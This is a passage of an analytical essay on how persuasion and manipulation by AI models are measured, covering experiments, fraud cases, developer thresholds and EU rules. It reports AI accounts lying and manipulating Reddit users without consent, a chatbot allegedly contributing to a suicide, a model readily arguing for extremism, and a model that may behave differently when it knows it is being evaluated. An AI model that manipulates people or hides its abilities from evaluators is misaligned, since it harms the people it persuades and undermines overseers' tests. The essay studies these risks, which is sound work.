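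The experiment broke the forum's rules against bots and undisclosed AI, and none of its subjects had consented. The researchers said that a university ethics committee had approved the project and that its benefits substantially outweighed its risks. The moderators called the experiment psychological manipulation, complained to the university and asked the researchers not to publish. Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands.

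In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) says that the AI accounts on Reddit changed people's minds at a rate in the 98th percentile of the forum's users. In an earlier OpenAI test, contractors rated GPT-4o's arguments at about the 78th percentile of human replies from the same forum. Linch sees this as a sign that laboratory tests underestimate AI, partly because the Reddit accounts lied freely, as a real manipulator would.

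But the two percentiles measure different things. On Reddit, the people who had posted an opinion reported whether a reply had changed their mind. In OpenAI's test, outsiders judged how persuasive an argument seemed. Chen and colleagues criticise that test because judgements of persuasiveness seldom match real changes of opinion. The difference between 78 and 98 may come from the measure, the false identities or the personal details, as well as from the setting.

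A ranking against other users is also weaker evidence of cause than a treatment effect. Forum members choose which posts to answer, and some prefer to answer people who are hard to persuade. To estimate what the AI added, researchers would have to choose at random which posts receive an AI reply, then compare how often posters in each group changed their minds.

Even a perfect comparison would apply only to an unusual audience, people who had asked to hear opposing arguments. The AI did not need to win their attention. The experiment is good evidence that AI arguments can persuade people who are unpaid and do not know they are in a study, but it does not measure how many people would stop to read those arguments elsewhere.

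### Cases of fraud

In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup transferred about $25 million to fraudsters. They had used deepfakes, AI-generated imitations of real people, to impersonate the company's finance chief and other colleagues on a video call with him. In this case, both the loss and the use of AI are well established.

The case is weak evidence about chatbots, though. The employee believed he was following instructions from his employer, so the deception depended much more on who seemed to be speaking than on how well they argued. A forged email might also have been enough, since criminals have long stolen large sums from companies by impersonating executives in writing.

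Total reported losses cannot show how much AI contributed either. Many victims never find out whether a person or a program wrote to them, and losses can also rise because more people pay by instant transfer or gangs hire more staff.

Heiding and colleagues (2024) measured how often people click a link in a phishing email, an early step in a fraud that is still several steps away from a loss. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, they sent 101 volunteers different kinds of email. Of those who got a generic message, 12% clicked, compared with 54% of those who got a message that an AI had researched and written for them and 54% of those who got one written by human experts. Because the researchers controlled who got which email, they could attribute the difference between 12% and 54% to the messages. The tie between AI and experts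 is much less certain, because with about 25 people per group, the margin of error on that difference is around 28 points.

### Deaths after conversations with companion chatbots

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play invented characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024. He had talked with one of the chatbots for months, and she alleged that it contributed to his death. The company and the family agreed to settle in January 2026, so the claim never went to trial.

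In such a case, the transcripts can show what the chatbot wrote, how the user replied and what happened next. If the chatbot encouraged self-harm or discouraged the user from confiding in his family, that is evidence of process harm. But one case cannot show how often such conversations end in harm or prevent it.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is more than a million people a week. Some of them would die by suicide whatever the chatbot wrote, so a death after a conversation doesn't show that the chatbot caused it. Others may be alive because the chatbot persuaded them to call someone, but newspapers are unlikely to report those cases.

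A small average effect could still mean many deaths. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 in every 100,000 users would die by suicide in a year without chatbots, and that chatbots raise the number to 11. Among 800 million users, that is 8,000 additional deaths. A trial would have to follow two groups of about 16 million people each for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Developers could learn more without exposing anyone to a manipulative chatbot. When they introduce a safer version, they could give it to randomly chosen users first and compare how often these users and those still on the old version later show signs of crisis. This would measure the effect of the change in safeguards, but not how the same people would have fared without any chatbot.

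### The dispute over missing effects

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the persuasive power found in these studies has not carried over to the real world. He wrote in November, after American midterm elections in which campaigns had spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans did about 90% of that spending and lost badly. Tadepalli reasons that if AI had changed many minds late in the campaign, Republicans should have beaten their polls. Instead, polls in key races had underestimated Democrats by about four points.

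Tadepalli also looks at foreign influence operations. OpenAI's first report on them described five that had used its models, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such operations spread. Some used ChatGPT to reply to their own posts because they were getting no other replies. His explanation is that experiments make persuasion easy, because participants volunteer their attention, trust the AI by default and probably do not hold their views very strongly.

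Simon had reached a similar conclusion in September, citing both the struggle for attention and the difficulty of changing a view that someone already holds. Linch also gives real-world outcomes more weight than the experiments. He puts current AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional persuader, using a broad definition of persuasion that includes building relationships and seizing attention.

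The evidence from the midterms is weaker than Tadepalli suggests. Most of the spending he cites went on advertisements made with the help of AI, whereas the experiments tested conversations. He also writes that only 10% to 20% of the people who answered one campaign's chatbot stayed for an hour. CBS News attributes the 1.7% to the Parsi campaign, but the 10% to 20% to a partner at Vector Political, who was describing people who reply to texts. An hour is also much longer than the nine minutes that paid participants in *The Levers of Political Persuasion* averaged.

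The polls cannot settle the question either. In the worked example, a campaign whose chatbot moves support by 10 points per conversation gains 0.034 points overall. The polling error in the midterms was more than 100 times that size, and polls can be wrong for many reasons. Polls would also include voters whom AI had persuaded early, so those voters would not cause a gap between the polls and the result. Tadepalli's facts support the claim that AI persuasion did not visibly change the elections, but they don't show that AI is less persuasive in conversation than the experiments found, because low engagement would have hidden even a large effect per conversation.

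Defenders of the experiments can reply that real-world effects may be too recent to see. Convos, which supplies campaign chatbots, worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and aimed for more than 100 in 2026. Katie Harbath, a political consultant formerly at Facebook, told CBS News that campaigns were still experimenting. Linch adds that studies lag behind the newest models and that ethical and practical limits keep researchers from drawing out everything the models can do.

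Real-world effects may also be hidden. OpenAI can report only the influence operations it detects, and clumsy ones are presumably easier to catch. The Zurich accounts argued with Reddit users for months before the forum's moderators revealed the experiment. But if every absence of evidence counts as a sign of concealment, nothing could ever show that AI persuasion is rare. Those who argue that effects are hidden should therefore say what they expect researchers to find and by when.

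Campaigns could measure the effect themselves by texting voters and randomly assigning those who reply to a chatbot that argues for the candidate or one that just answers questions about how to vote. The expected difference would be 10 points, and about 400 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting it. For the same chance of detecting a 4-point difference after a month, the campaign would need about 2,500 people per group who answered a second survey. Randomizing before the texts go out would require a much larger sample. If 1.7% of voters reply, the expected difference between a texted half of the list and an untexted half would be only 0.17 points. Detecting that with the same chance would take about 1.4 million voters in each half, more people than live in any congressional district.

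Such a trial would measure persuasion among people who chose to answer and whom no researcher paid. It would not cover the assistants and companions that people already consult every day. Tadepalli limits his argument to politics and social media, and Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users come to trust them. Parsi's campaign lost 98% of its targets at the stage of getting their attention. Whoever controls a popular assistant's instructions can skip that stage, because people already use the assistant.

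## How do developers and regulators use the results?

Developers have to decide whether to release a model before anyone can observe its effect on the public. Google DeepMind bases part of that decision on experiments with paid volunteers, and European rules give other developers a reason to run similar ones. Such experiments can show that one model is more persuasive than another, but they are much weaker evidence that a model is safe, especially when they are small.

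### Google DeepMind's threshold

Google DeepMind organises its work on severe risks around "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could contribute to severe harm. It added a level for harmful manipulation in the third version of its safety rules (Google DeepMind, 2025). Under the current *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), a model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", so that one can reasonably expect additional harm, compared with a world without generative AI, "at severe scale".

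Human experiments mainly provide evidence about the first half of this definition. Whether a change in behaviour would lead to severe harm is a matter of judgement, and the definition gives no figure for "substantially" or "severe". Google DeepMind calls the level exploratory and expects it may change considerably.

Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each critical level, which should give warning before a model reaches that level. If a model crosses the threshold, staff and outside experts examine how close it is to the critical level. They may then add safeguards, or adjust the threshold if they conclude that the level is still distant. For this risk, the company considers a model below the critical level acceptable to release. It may also release a model that has reached the level if safeguards reduce the risk enough. In judging that, it may consider whether other companies already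 offer equally capable models with weaker safeguards.

The April 2026 version also introduced lower "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe. These levels cover weapons of mass destruction and the risk that people lose control of AI, but not manipulation. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk called the update an improvement overall but criticised the company for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

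### How the company judged its Gemini models

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a study of 610 people in the UK. Of these, 421 talked with a chatbot that had instructions to persuade them of a position and a list of manipulative tactics it could use. The other 189 read cards with arguments for or against the position. The researchers recorded changes in opinion and whether people would donate to a related cause or sign a petition.

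Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, both influenced people more than the cards did on most measures, and the difference between the two models was not statistically significant. Google DeepMind concluded that the results were not near the alert threshold and that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the critical level. The newer model used manipulative tactics more often, whether or not it was told to, but the company gave more weight to how much the model influenced people because the critical level concerns what someone could achieve by misusing it.

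In February 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reported that the new model's largest odds ratio for a change of belief was 3.6, the same as Gemini 3 Pro's and again below the alert threshold. The size of the effect behind that number depends on how many card readers changed their beliefs:

| Card readers who changed their beliefs | Chatbot users who changed theirs, at an odds ratio of 3.6 | Difference |
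|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16% | 11 points |
| 20% | 47% | 27 points |
| 50% | 78% | 28 points |

The model card gives neither these percentages nor the odds ratio that would trigger an alert, so outsiders can't tell how close the model came to triggering one. Reporting the largest of several odds ratios helps avoid missing a danger, but it is a poor way to compare models because the largest of several uncertain estimates tends to be too high.

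### OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI

OpenAI once had a threshold of this kind. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four categories of severe risk, and OpenAI rated GPT-4o medium risk in that category. In April 2025 it removed persuasion from the tracked categories and said it would deal with the risk through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning with its products and investigations of misuse. Under the 2025 version, the result of a persuasion experiment would not by itself trigger the framework's safeguards, however large the effect.

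Anthropic acknowledged the risks of highly persuasive models in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, but set no threshold because it thought persuasion was not yet well enough understood. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers harmful manipulation in its assessment of dangerous capabilities, alongside cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction.

A company without a persuasion threshold may still train its models to refuse the worst requests. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) asked models to argue for actions such as joining extremist movements. OpenAI's and Anthropic's recent models almost never complied, but Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request, without any trick to get around its safeguards. Google DeepMind, the only one of the companies compared that has an explicit threshold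 for manipulation, therefore had the most compliant model. The test measures whether a model will try to persuade, not whether it would succeed, so it does not contradict Google DeepMind's finding on efficacy.

### The European tests

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans certain manipulative AI systems outright. To fall under its main clause on manipulation, a system has to meet several conditions, and a small-stakes experiment provides evidence for some of them:

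| Condition | What an experiment can show |
|---|---|
| The system uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques | Transcripts show which tactics it used |
| These appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision | Comparing a manipulative version with an honest one gives partial evidence |
| People make a decision they would not otherwise have made | The treatment effect on choices estimates how often this happens |
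| The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm | No direct evidence |

The experiments fit the third condition best and the condition of significant harm least. A shopper who takes a sponsored novel from a chatbot loses at most a few dollars. Akbulut and colleagues deliberately counted outcomes that fall short of the legal standard, partly because they also wanted to detect lesser harms.

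The words "reasonably likely" leave some room for inference, so a regulator investigating a chatbot that sells fraudulent investments would not have to wait for victims. The regulator could combine an experiment showing that the chatbot's tactics change decisions with separate evidence of how much money buyers lose. The article also covers harm to groups, which might help a regulator argue that many small losses add up, though a court would have to decide whether they do.

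Article 5 applies to particular systems that companies sell or use, but most persuasion experiments test a general model with instructions that the researchers wrote. Their results show what a developer's customer could build with the model. Only testing the finished product would reveal what it does.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is closer to what the experiments measure. Developers of the most capable models can follow this voluntary code to show that they comply with the Act. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks they must assess, along with cyberattacks, loss of control and weapons of mass destruction. The Code describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. This description includes large improvements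 in a model's ability to persuade, particularly over several turns of conversation.

Akbulut and colleagues describe both the Act and the Code as defining manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes. That description fits Article 5 of the Act better than it fits the Code, because under the Code a more persuasive model can be a concern before it has harmed anyone. An experiment in which a new model wins many more donations than an old one is therefore relevant evidence under the Code. But it doesn't show how the model would affect a whole population, or a minister deciding whether to close a border.

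OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025, and xAI signed the Code's safety chapter. So OpenAI has committed to assessing manipulation in Europe even though it removed persuasion from the tracked categories of its own framework.

### Comparing models and declaring them safe

Developers and regulators need different evidence depending on whether they want to rank several models, find out whether a new model exceeds an old one, or establish that a model is safe to release.

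To rank models, researchers have to test them on the same kind of people, with the same tasks and comparison group, but they do not need to know how large the effects would be outside the laboratory. If participants' wish to please the researchers adds 3 points to every model's result, the order stays the same. But Google DeepMind's odds ratios compare its models with information cards, so nobody can use them to rank those models against another company's model tested against a neutral chat. A ranking also holds only for the outcome measured. The petition experiments, for example, gave no evidence that the versions best at changing opinions won the most signatures.

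Showing that a new model is more persuasive than an old one requires fewer comparisons, but enough participants to detect a modest gain. Researchers should test both models at the same time, because people may grow used to AI persuasion or become warier of it between studies. A clear increase, even when the stakes are small, suggests that the developer's earlier safety assessment may no longer apply.

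To declare a model safe, a developer has to show that any effect is smaller than some limit and that an effect below this limit would not lead to severe harm in the world. Researchers can test the first claim with a large enough sample, but the second depends on stakes, targets and opportunities that the experiment leaves out.

### How many people would a test need?

Suppose 40% of the people who talk with the old model sign a petition, and a developer wants to know if the new model raises that to 45%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the increase. The standard formula for the number of people in each group is:

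n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two signing rates, 1.96 comes from the accepted risk of a false alarm and 0.84 from the desired chance of detection. With the figures filled in:

- The chosen error rates give (1.96 + 0.84)² = 7.84.
- The variation in people's choices gives 0.40 × 0.60 + 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.4875.
- The squared difference is 0.05² = 0.0025.
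- The result is 7.84 × 0.4875 ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 1,530 people per group, or 3,060 in total.

Detecting a difference half as large would take about four times as many.

The Gemini 3 Pro study was much smaller. Even if 421 people talked with each of the two models, the study would have had only about a 31% chance of detecting an increase from 40% to 45%. If the 421 people were split between the two models, the chance was about 18%. The lack of a significant difference between Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor is therefore weak evidence that they are equally persuasive.

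If exactly 40% of each group of 421 people had signed, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would still run from −6.6 to +6.6 points, so the new model could be 5 points more persuasive. With 1,530 people per group, the same result would give an interval of about −3.5 to +3.5 points, which rules out a 5-point increase. A developer that claims a new model is no more dangerous should be able to show that the whole interval lies below the increase it worries about.

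Small gains can also accumulate unnoticed. If each of five successive models is 3 points more persuasive than the one before, the last is 15 points more persuasive than the original. A comparison with 421 people per group has about a 14% chance of detecting each step, so the chance of missing all five is nearly even. Comparing every model with the same cards, as Google DeepMind does, offers some protection, because the total gain should eventually be detectable against that fixed baseline.

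Even 3,060 people are too few to rule out rare disasters. If none of 1,530 people gave in to a dangerous request, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 510, at 95% confidence.

### Did the test try hard enough?

Even a test with a large sample will underestimate how persuasive an AI can be if the AI in the test was less persuasive than it could have been. A fraudster can try dozens of instructions and keep the one that works best. In the second petition experiment, the best strategy raised signing by 7.5 points more than the worst. A developer who had tested only the worst would have underestimated the model's effect by more than the 5 points the large sample was meant to detect.

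Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability. In a persuasion test, this involves trying many strategies, allowing conversations as long as a real manipulator would use, and dealing with refusals. A refusal to manipulate a participant shows that the model's safeguards worked on that occasion, but the model may still be very persuasive if someone later gets around them. Under the Code of Practice, developers should match the efforts of realistic misusers, and Google DeepMind says it tries to give models suitable tools and computing power. For instance, it tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode, which lets the model reason for longer. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a separate part on elicitation in its manipulation chapter.

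A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review of that report, thezvi writes that the new model is much more often aware that it is being evaluated, though it is unclear how much this affects the results. If a chatbot held back during an experiment, the result would be reassuring but a poor guide to its behaviour with customers.

These problems matter far less when a test finds a large effect. If a carelessly instructed chatbot gets many people to give up their money, a carefully instructed one can presumably do at least as well. A positive result therefore sets a lower limit on what a model can do, but a null result sets an upper limit only if the researchers tried hard to find an effect and recruited enough people to detect it.

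Researchers cannot ethically try as hard to manipulate people as a criminal would. King wrote in March 2026 that Google DeepMind was exploring how to test manipulation ethically in higher-stakes situations, such as conversations about deeply held personal beliefs. The company also plans to study audio, video and AI systems that can act on their own.

### Can cheaper tests replace people?

Cost is a poor reason to keep a study small. At £12 an hour for 20 minutes each, 3,060 participants would cost about £12,000 in wages, plus any bonuses. But recruitment and ethical review take time, and a developer may want to test dozens of versions of a model before release. An automated test could run overnight.

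One option is to have a language model read the transcripts and look for manipulation. Shen and colleagues tried four existing methods of this kind on the 1,035 conversations in their PUPPET study, with GPT-4o as the judge. In one method, the judge rated the chatbot's persuasiveness from 1 to 5, and the ratings had a correlation of only 0.14 with the size of people's belief change. Whether the chatbot used any of the listed unethical strategies had practically no relation to belief change. Akbulut and colleagues likewise found that counts of manipulative tactics did not consistently predict whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour. Reading transcripts is still useful for measuring process harm.

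Shen and colleagues then asked language models to predict each person's change of belief directly. The predictions correlated with the real changes at about 0.3 to 0.5, so they accounted for roughly 9% to 25% of the variation. The predicted changes were also consistently smaller than the real ones.

The underestimation might have little effect on a ranking. If a predictor estimates every chatbot's effect at half its true size, the most persuasive one still comes first. The same error is dangerous in a safety decision, because a chatbot that moves people by 12 points would seem to move them by 6 and might be approved under a limit of 10. Even the ranking is uncertain, because the correlations describe differences between individual conversations, all with GPT-4o. A predictor that works moderately well on those may fail on a newer model that persuades in different ways.

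Researchers can also use a second language model to simulate the person. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) simulates a court hearing evidence from real trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The prosecution wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, while the court wants the right verdict. The court revises its belief after each of three rounds of evidence.

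The researchers gave the court different rules for revising its beliefs. One of them, named after the economist David Grether, can be written for two possible verdicts as:

new odds of guilt = (strength of the evidence)^β × (old odds of guilt)^α

The strength of the evidence is how many times likelier it is if the defendant is guilty than if he is innocent. When α and β both equal 1, this is Bayes' rule, the standard rule for rational updating. A β below 1 describes someone who reacts too little to evidence, and an α below 1 someone who gives too little weight to what they believed before. Suppose a court thinks there is a 20% chance of guilt, so the odds are 0.25, and then hears evidence that is four times likelier if the defendant is guilty:

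| Simulated court | New odds | New belief in guilt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian (α = 1, β = 1) | 4 × 0.25 = 1 | 50% | +30 points |
| Reacts too little to evidence (α = 1, β = 0.5) | 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 | 33% | +13 points |
| Neglects its earlier belief (α = 0.5, β = 1) | 4 × 0.5 = 2 | 67% | +47 points |

The same argument seems more than three times as persuasive under one simulated court's rule as under another's. A developer who simulates the public also has to choose a rule or accept the language model's default.

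The choice of model matters too. Cheng and colleagues found that large models could follow the rules when instructed to, but small ones often could not. Without those instructions, large models came fairly close to Bayesian updating, which real people often depart from. Further training reduced small models' errors on unfamiliar versions of the rules by 26.5%. However, a model that follows a rule accurately helps predict human behaviour only if people follow that rule too.

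Simulated people may be most useful for elicitation. Cheng and colleagues trained small models to persuade several kinds of simulated recipient instead of only Bayesian ones. This increased the average belief change they achieved by 2.5% to 12%, even when the recipient was a different model, GPT-5-mini. A developer could similarly use simulations to search hundreds of persuasion strategies, then test the best few on people. The search might favour strategies that work only on language models, so it should also include some that have already worked on people.
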